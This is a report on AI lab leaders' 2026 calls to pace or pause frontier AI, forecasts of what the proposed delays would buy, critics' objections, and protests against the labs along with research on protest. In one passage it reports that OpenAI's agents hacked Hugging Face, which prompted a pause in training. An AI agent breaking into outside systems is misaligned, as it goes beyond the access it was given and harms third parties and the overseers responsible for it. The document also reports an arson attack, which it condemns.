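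In the same essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. His claim that a pause is undesirable is hard to reconcile with the June post. The first reason might no longer apply if Chinese labs had verifiably stopped, but the other two apply to any pause, including the one that Anthropic expected to join. His claim that a pause is infeasible is consistent with the post, because the systems for verifying one do not exist.

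He added in brackets, referring to his belief that AI can be built safely, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is a stronger statement than the pledge, because it does not depend on what other companies do. But it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which nobody outside can check, whereas the 2023 policy named tests that a model could fail.

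### How much time the new measures buy

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. He compared the idea to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

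Under the pledge, a lab could stop training models and still use its existing ones for frontier research. Anthropic's waiting period partly addresses this by barring the company from using each new model for such research for two weeks, though it can still use the previous model, which may be nearly as good.

Two groups of forecasters have estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's figures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model of how AI research might speed itself up.

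| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
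| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians, so the model gives a longer delay half the time and a shorter one the other half. The six-week postponement adds only two or three days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the run in January with better methods. A 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and the delays accumulate.

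All of these numbers come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so the two sets of estimates do not confirm each other. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The figure also covers only the postponed run, not the transfer of more than 100 people to other work. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) made that point, arguing that the transfers and other costly steps made Anthropic's announcement more than a delay.

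The estimate also measures only when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Amodei said the delay was meant to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of security work might achieve a good deal even if those capabilities arrived at almost the same time. The estimate is a poor measure of that benefit, but it is a fair basis for judging that the delay only slightly resembles a pause.

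Gould and Bostock compared the waiting period with Amodei's own goal. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about four months. They concluded that his proposals in their current form would not give him the time he wanted.

Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop completely, was harsher. In September he had compared the labs to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposed, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

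### Altman's limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman made a different proposal. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his call for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", so that people would "remain in control of the future". Under his proposal, the limits could rise as safety measures proved effective and people's abilities grew.

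This limit would be a ceiling on ability, which a lab could approach as fast as it liked. A lab that reached the ceiling would have to stop until someone raised it, so the effect could resemble a pause triggered by capability. Altman would need a reliable way to measure how much smarter than people a model is, and Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that this would be hard. In the passages that Landymore quotes, he did not say what the limit would be or who would set it. In a company blog post published the same day, he called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

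Landymore found it absurd that Altman, who heads one of the world's biggest AI companies, should worry aloud about progress being too fast, and wrote, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Steven Sinofsky made the same complaint about the July letter, and both criticisms are weak because a company may be unable to achieve much alone. Landymore's criticism would be fairer if Altman had refused a direct offer to stop together, but Altman could easily answer it by making the pledge.

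### Self-interest before a share offering

Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Fortune pointed out that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public when it published the June post. Constellation Research's writer joked that reading about Claude's dangerous abilities made a Claude subscription seem necessary. The joke reflects a serious complaint that warning about a product's power also advertises it. A company close to selling shares might also gain by looking more responsible than its competitors.

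Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly made sacrifices for its principles. In the November essay he wrote that it had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees, judging that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

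The timing gives the critics some support for June and September but less for November. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading, too late to raise the price Anthropic sold them for. The delay does not seem to have cost shareholders anything. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. Their reaction fits the estimate that the delay would hardly slow the company down, and makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice than Amodei suggested.

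Mowshowitz has a deeper objection to what Amodei calls the "race to the top", the theory that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt safer practices by setting a good example. Amodei concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices but also try to keep up with its models, and even the best of those practices are still badly inadequate.

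### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump official, has been the most prominent critic from the other side. He accuses the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, often to keep out competitors. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences and have a reputation for bureaucracy. Amodei defended Anthropic in a rare post on X. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

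On the night of the September endorsements, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily instead of waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks opposes a slowdown and the marchers wanted one, but both asked the companies to back their words with a commitment of their own. Anthropic's evaluators, waiting period and delay partly meet his challenge, while OpenAI's call for a limit on superintelligence does not.

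Amodei's proposals for legislation are also a kind of answer. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training or using a new frontier model, and to submit to tests and embedded evaluators. The government could block dangerous models, even those used only inside a company. A large company can afford this more easily than a small one, which worries Sacks. But Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company seeking lenient rules for itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

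Berkowitz suggested another motive, that publicly endorsing safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Congress was 51 days from an election, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. That motive would explain why four rivals agreed within nine hours, but it does not show that any of them was insincere. Amodei had signed the employees' letter two months earlier.

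### China

Sacks and others also argued that if American companies slowed down, China would catch up. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having similar second thoughts. Amodei accepts that this is a danger, and his plan limits the slowdown because of it. In September he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, above all China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead.

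In November he put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, which is shorter than the extra year or two he wanted in September. To get that time, he would need either to widen the lead, which is one reason he supports restrictions on chip exports, or to reach an agreement with China. In November he also praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, the kind of modest beginning that MIRI's team had recommended.

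Lifland thinks Amodei relies far too little on such an agreement. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Under the pledge, nobody stops until everyone has agreed. Lifland's plan avoids that wait, but America would lose some of its lead if the negotiations failed.

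### Where each lab stands

By early December 2026, Anthropic had the most detailed position and had taken the most steps. The statements by Hassabis and Musk date from September.

| Lab | Closest statement to the pledge | Condition | Is it a commitment? | Steps and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It expects to slow down or temporarily pause (June) | Other labs near the frontier verifiably do the same, and systems exist to check them | No, it is a forecast by the company | Embedded evaluators, a 14-day wait before using new models for research, and a training run delayed until January or later |
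| OpenAI | Altman agrees on the need to pace the frontier (September) and wants limits on superintelligence (November) | None stated | No | Part of its training paused for a time in August |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis says Amodei's plan has the right direction (September) | The details need working out | No | Some senior staff signed the July letter, which binds nobody |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Musk says "Dario is right" (September) | None stated | No | Musk attended the White House meeting on the voluntary accord |

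## Whether protest moves AI companies, and the marches that followed

By the autumn of 2026 the leaders of all four labs were calling for a slower pace, and Stop the AI Race had been protesting outside their offices for much of the year. Whether the protests contributed to those calls depends partly on how a few hundred people in the street could influence some of the most valuable companies in the world, and the organisers gave more than one answer.

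### How a march is supposed to work

Trazzi initially placed his hopes in the labs' own staff. He had argued during the hunger strikes that a protest outside a lab would start arguments among its staff, and researchers are hard to replace, so executives have reason to listen to them. In *You should come to The AI Protest*, an invitation to the July march, an activist whom Trazzi calls Ronak went further and asked employees to join the crowd. Ronak argued that lab employees, unlike nurses and artists, can tell politicians that they understand the models because they build them. For those who feared being singled out, Ronak suggested a small conditional pledge. If ten colleagues agreed to go together, the story would be about "employees attending" rather than any one of them.

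The executives were the formal target. A chief executive who faces a simple question in public has to answer it, dodge it or stay silent, and people learn something from each response. Trazzi writes in *Michael Trazzi's Shortform* that he also messaged Altman privately four days after the March march, asking him to clarify his view of a conditional pause. A reader there doubted that this could work on Hassabis, since Google owns DeepMind and Google's chief executive or shareholders might overrule him.

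A march can also benefit the people who take part. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University who studies protest, said in Scientific American's *A Science Protest Offers Insight into the Science of Protesting* (2025) that the main purpose of a protest is "to channel outrage into something else", such as lasting membership of a movement. One reader of Ronak's invitation described a small example of this. They had gone reluctantly to some PauseAI protests in Britain, expecting anger and slogans, and were glad to meet thoughtful people whose work they respected.

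By July, Trazzi had moved from trying to convince executives towards raising political salience, the attention voters and politicians pay to an issue. His announcement of the July march, reproduced in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026), asked each company to stop if every other major AI company "(and China)" did the same. When a reader asked how anyone would make Chinese labs stop, Trazzi replied that they would do so under an agreement between the United States and China. Chief executives cannot sign such an agreement, so the move towards politics fits what he was asking for.

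### The march of 11 July

The July march, called The AI Protest, was on a Saturday, like the one in March. The marchers went from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisers left out xAI this time, though Trazzi said the demand still covered it.

The organizers had also assembled a wider coalition of 13 groups, by Trazzi's count, and a healthcare workers' union endorsed the march. Scott Alexander told his readers to expect half the crowd to come from the AI safety community and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups", and thought a protest like this needed that mix.

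Turnout estimates range from about 200 to 400. The lower figure is weak evidence because it matches what Trazzi had predicted four days earlier. Hunter, who photographed the march for the local news site Mission Local, wrote of "hundreds", and Sloan, who took part, put the crowd in the "low hundreds". The march was therefore at least roughly as big as the one in March and may have been twice as big.

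Sloan's reasons for going are more informative than the numbers. He wrote that he would have skipped a march about AI being bad in general, but went to this one because it had an objective somebody could meet. He thought Anthropic's June post already contained the spirit of the demand, "encumbered by a few extra clauses". As the marchers passed a baseball stadium during a game, he supposed that most of the fans inside would agree more with the protesters than with the AI companies. That was a guess, but the campaign now wanted to reach people like those fans. The difficulty was turning vague agreement into something a politician would notice.

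### Occupations, and an appeal to San Francisco

In August some protesters became more confrontational. Thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours on 10 August before police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Stop the AI Race instead protested persistently. According to a reader commenting on Trazzi's posts, its members had been occupying the entrances of OpenAI's New York office every weekday since August, and had done the same in San Francisco for eight weeks.

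Weekday protests suit the original plan better than a Saturday march because employees have to walk past them. But in March, the people whom Platformer's reporter took to be employees looked away.

Stop the AI Race scheduled its next march for Thursday 17 September, five days after Amodei's September essay, with a planned route from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall. Trazzi said that Amodei and Altman had both asked for government help in slowing AI down but the federal government had not responded, so the campaign would ask local authorities to step in. The marchers wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in San Francisco.

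This request lacked the pledge's best feature, which was that each company would pause only if the others did. A pause in one city would stop work at OpenAI and Anthropic while Google DeepMind's researchers in London and every lab in China carried on, so it would be close to a unilateral pause for the companies affected. It is also unclear whether a city could enforce a pause, since a company can train its models in data centres elsewhere.

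Some of the campaign's sympathisers also disliked the idea of a local ban. One reader of Trazzi's announcement thought it sounded implausible when the movement needed to look realistic, and worried that people would see San Francisco elites trying to set the rules for everyone else. Another agreed that the White House could easily dismiss a ban as Democratic interference, but still favoured protesting at OpenAI and Anthropic. That reader thought "villains are good for stories", and that visible opposition would show politicians that people outside the labs cared about AI safety.

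The television station KTVU counted only about two dozen people at the march. The organisers had published the plan just two days beforehand and chosen a weekday morning, on the last day of Dreamforce, a big technology conference run by the software company Salesforce. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, connected the march with Amodei's essay and with OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale. Torrez, reporting for KTVU, summarised the protesters' purpose as expressing "their disapproval of artificial intelligence" during the conference. That summary left out the emergency declaration and the fact that the leaders of the companies under protest had just called for a slowdown themselves.

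### "Freeze AI Now"

The nonprofit Irreplaceable organised the October protest, and Stop the AI Race took part. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to press for federal laws, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The nonprofit called a national walkout for Tuesday 20 October, with rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses.

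Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names 18 partner organisations, including not only Stop the AI Race and Krueger's group Evitable but also the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, and Food & Water Watch. In San Francisco, about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI, and Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, was one of the speakers.

The protesters wanted development to stop so that the public and Congress could set rules for AI. They addressed this demand to lawmakers and did not make it conditional on what rival labs did. The protest was also much broader than the one in March, which had asked three executives for a conditional promise. KQED's reporter saw signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

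| Date (2026) | Organiser | What protesters asked for | Turnout in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 21 March | Stop the AI Race | Chief executives promise to pause if every other lab does | 150 to 200 |
| Saturday 11 July | Stop the AI Race, with a coalition | The same promise, with China named in the condition | About 200 to 400 |
| Thursday 17 September | Stop the AI Race | The city declares an emergency and enforces a pause | About two dozen |
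| Tuesday 20 October | Irreplaceable, with 18 partners | A freeze while Congress and the public set rules | About two dozen |

The two large protests fell on Saturdays and the two small ones on working days, so the decline in numbers does not show that support was fading. The October crowd was also one of many across the country. But the table suggests that the campaign could not yet draw a large crowd at short notice, even in a week when its cause was widely covered in newspapers. Ronak's reading list includes a warning about this from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whose book *Twitter and Tear Gas* argues that the internet lets movements assemble large marches without first building the organisation that sustained older ones.

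### What research on protest has found

The strongest studies of protest concern elections, governments and ordinary companies, so applying them to AI labs takes some guesswork.

The best-known finding, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, is that nonviolent campaigns around the world between 1900 and 2006 were about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. Activists often cite a related rule of thumb that governments give way once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. But Chenoweth and Stephan studied attempts to bring down governments or drive out occupiers, which have little in common with asking a company to promise a conditional pause.

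A harder problem is that people protest most where they already have support, so a town with a big rally might have voted the same way without it. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) addressed this by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it didn't. The conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across America on 15 April 2009, and rain kept people at home in some places for reasons unrelated to local politics. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester produced more than one extra Republican vote.

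This is good evidence that turnout itself can matter. It supports Trazzi's shift towards politics, since the rallies had their effect by influencing voters and members of Congress. But those rallies took place in hundreds of towns, each with a representative who wanted to be re-elected. A march in one city, for a demand that no candidate has adopted, gives politicians much less to fear.

*Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (King and Soule, 2007) examined how share prices moved after protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. Protests influenced investors more when they concerned workers or consumers and when the press covered them widely. They had less influence when the company had already received a lot of coverage, because investors had other information to go on. These findings suggest that a march about extinction would have less influence on investors,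 especially when it targets companies that are in the news every day. On this evidence, a protest about jobs would have a better chance, at least against a publicly traded company.

Disruptive protest may indirectly help moderate groups. Researchers at Social Change Lab, a British protest research group, and their colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. If AI protests work the same way, StopAI's blockades might make the conditional pledge look reasonable by comparison. The study's strength is that the researchers followed people through a real protest, but they could not randomly assign who heard about it.

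*Go Mobilize* examines a closer parallel, the European protests of the late 1990s against genetically modified (GM) crops. The study chose this case because GM crops, like AI, looked revolutionary and profitable and had powerful companies behind them, and because opponents succeeded without a disaster to point to. The European Union approved no new GM crops for several years around the turn of the century, which shows that protest can help stop a lucrative technology. However, Europeans could refuse GM food while Americans kept growing it, whereas a pause on AI in one region does not protect that region from models built elsewhere. AI had not had its "Fukushima" when the study appeared, but by the autumn of 2026 companies and politicians had several alarming incidents to discuss, which strengthens the protesters' case.

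A 2025 survey by Seismic, cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, found that every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. It also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Transformer described the March crowd as mostly men, so the organisers had recruited few of the people most worried about AI.

Fisher's team surveyed a rally for science in Washington in March 2025 and found that about 22 per cent of participants had never protested before, while 45 per cent had contacted an elected official in the past year. If Stop the AI Race had asked marchers the same two questions in March and again in July, it would have learned whether it was reaching new people and whether they did anything afterwards.

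### Did the protests move the companies?

The companies' language moved closer to the demand for a conditional pause after March 2026, but so much else happened in those months that the timing is little evidence that the march caused the shift.

| What changed | Latest protests before it | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's new principles for OpenAI, 26 April | The March march, and Trazzi's message to Altman | An attack on Altman's home, and a trial against Musk about to begin |
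| Anthropic's post on a verified slowdown, 4 June | The March march | Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code |
| The employees' letter, late July | The July march | A summer of rapid gains in capability |
| Four leaders endorse pacing, 12 September | The occupations in August | The Hugging Face hack, and open alarm among staff |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, 30 November | The October walkout | Anthropic judged its security and alignment inadequate for the next model |

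The day after Altman published his principles, Trazzi pointed to a passage in which Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other labs on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Trazzi noted that this came a month after the march and his direct message. He first wrote that Altman "asserts" a pause may be necessary, but softened the wording after a reader objected that Altman had not mentioned a pause. He still thought "before" could reasonably imply one. Another reader thought Altman would change his mind when it suited him.

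The objection is sound. Working with regulators before the next step might not require a long pause, and in the same document Altman left out the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival. One could just as easily read the new principles as a retreat. Trazzi himself said that the trial, which began that day, might be relevant.

Anthropic's June post is a better candidate because, like the pledge, it says the company would slow down if others verifiably did. But in the February version of its policy, before the march, Anthropic had already tied some of its delays to what competitors were doing. A conditional promise is also the obvious answer to a collective action problem, so Anthropic and the protesters could have arrived at it separately.

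By summer, people inside the industry were giving their own reasons for a slowdown. At the end of July, Axios attributed the momentum for one to "a summer of extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities." More than 1,200 lab employees had signed the July letter by the time Nolan (2026) reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories' main worry was that AI research would soon be automated. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

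In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a technical reason for slowing down. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (statement reproduced in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). The month before, OpenAI had paused part of its training after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

Staff pressure was most visible in the week of Amodei's essay. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The same day, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. On the 10th, Leo Gao of OpenAI called for a slowdown, and Amodei published his essay on the 12th. Irreplaceable then used these statements to recruit people for its walkout,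 so influence also ran from the labs to the protesters.

None of this rules out an effect. Protests might have encouraged employees to speak, and employees might then have persuaded executives, which is the route Trazzi described in 2025. The trouble is that the executives' statements are about as likely either way. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the protests made a real difference. If they did, a shift like September's would have been 90 per cent likely, and if they did not, the hacks and new models would still have made it 80 per cent likely. Seeing the shift should raise the estimate only from 20 to 22 per cent:

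(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

Better evidence would be something that rarely appears unless protest mattered. The clearest example is an internal email showing that an executive changed a statement because of the march. If, for illustration, such an email had a 30 per cent chance of surfacing where protest mattered and a 2 per cent chance where it did not, finding one would raise the same estimate from 20 to 79 per cent. Lawsuits sometimes make company emails public, and people who leave the labs could say what persuaded them.

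Anonymous surveys of staff would also help, especially if someone had asked the same employees about a pause shortly before and after a protest at their office. If support for a pause rose after the July march but before the Hugging Face hack became known, the rise would be hard to attribute to the hack.

Comparing companies is a flawed way to test whether protest works. Protesters went to Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly but to xAI only in March, and Anthropic has since done the most while xAI has done almost nothing. This pattern would fit protest having an effect, but it would also fit protesters choosing the companies most likely to listen, which is why Trazzi had recommended Anthropic in 2025. The comparison would be fairer if the campaign had chosen which offices to visit at random.

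The protests probably did not cause the September endorsements, which had stronger and more immediate causes. They may have made it a little easier for employees to speak up, and they gave reporters and critics a precise question to check the executives' statements against. There is even less evidence about whether they made AI a bigger political issue. Senator Bernie Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, according to Transformer, so at least one prominent politician was interested before the march.

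### Pressure to look safe

Some people who want AI to slow down think public protest is the wrong approach. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2023, with what he called moderate confidence, that building significant public pressure for a pause would be bad. He expected the labs to respond by trying to look good. The most valuable alignment work is technical and hard to explain, so they might favour projects that the public could understand. In the extreme case, public relations and compliance staff would replace the safety teams. He feared that governments would also put appearances first, and compared this to banning plastic straws.

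Shah granted that public pressure would create the will to get things done, which he called a huge advantage. He also predicted that the public would demand an unconditional pause, because a conditional one was too subtle. Coverage of the March protest partly supports his prediction, since several outlets dropped the condition. The marchers kept it, and it was part of the appeal for Sloan.

This objection applies less to the pledge than to a general demand for safer AI. A company can publish an impressive safety report without making its models safer, but it cannot easily pretend to have stopped training if outsiders can check. The organisers gave up some of this advantage when they removed the mention of auditors from their wording.

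Shah also worried that early protests, which targeted the most safety-conscious labs, would put those labs at a disadvantage, so he was glad when activists turned to Meta. His concern still applies, because Stop the AI Race left xAI off its route in July. Anthropic's staff may be more receptive, but the campaign needs every lab to agree, so it cannot keep protesting only at the labs most likely to do so.

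### Broad coalitions

The campaign's allies disagree about whom to recruit. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that rich technology workers talking about extinction would not draw hundreds of people to a protest. He expected concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to do that. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, agreed. He fears extinction most, but thinks advocates have to take "side roads" to reach people who do not.

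Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a badly run popular movement could damage AI safety's two main political assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He also expects that when a coalition tries to address every complaint about AI, the eventual law will leave out extinction. Limits on data centres are easier to rally a crowd around, but they would not necessarily make the models safer.

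Ronak answered that people worried about water use or chatbots' effects on children would be there anyway, and that if those who fear extinction stayed at home, "the noise is all that's left". This is a fair reason for an individual to attend, but it does not settle what the organisers should ask for. A movement that gathers general anger at AI companies may find that someone more skilled decides how to use that anger. The companies might, for instance, offer an industry body that approves their own research and blocks everyone else's.

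The July march suggests a workable compromise, in which people who come for different reasons support one specific demand. The executives still had a single question to answer. In October the coalition was larger and its demand less specific, and the pledge was no longer visible.

### Rhetoric and violence

Some critics fear that telling people AI will kill everyone may lead somebody to violence. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, three weeks after the march, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Within two days police arrested two other people over shots fired at the house, and later released them pending investigation. Transformer,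 which describes both incidents, reports no connection between them.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had spoken at the San Francisco march in March. Stop the AI Race had promised that march would be peaceful, and Ronak described the July march as "fully legal and nonviolent", with a police escort throughout.

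The organisers' commitment does not bind listeners, and some advocates have been careless. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

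Transformer draws the opposite lesson from the attack. Climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and organised politics may give frightened people an alternative to violence. If the allegations are true, the suspect carried out the attack even though he had joined a law-abiding group's chat server, but one case cannot show which view is right.

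The campaign has both moral and self-interested reasons to distance itself from violence. Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. It found that counties near nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 per cent more of the vote. Violence begun by protesters shifted news coverage and public concern towards law and order, and in 1968 it probably moved white voters towards the Republicans. Many people on Instagram and Reddit cheered the attack on Altman's home, but if Wasow's findings apply here, their reaction would be a poor guide to how voters would respond.
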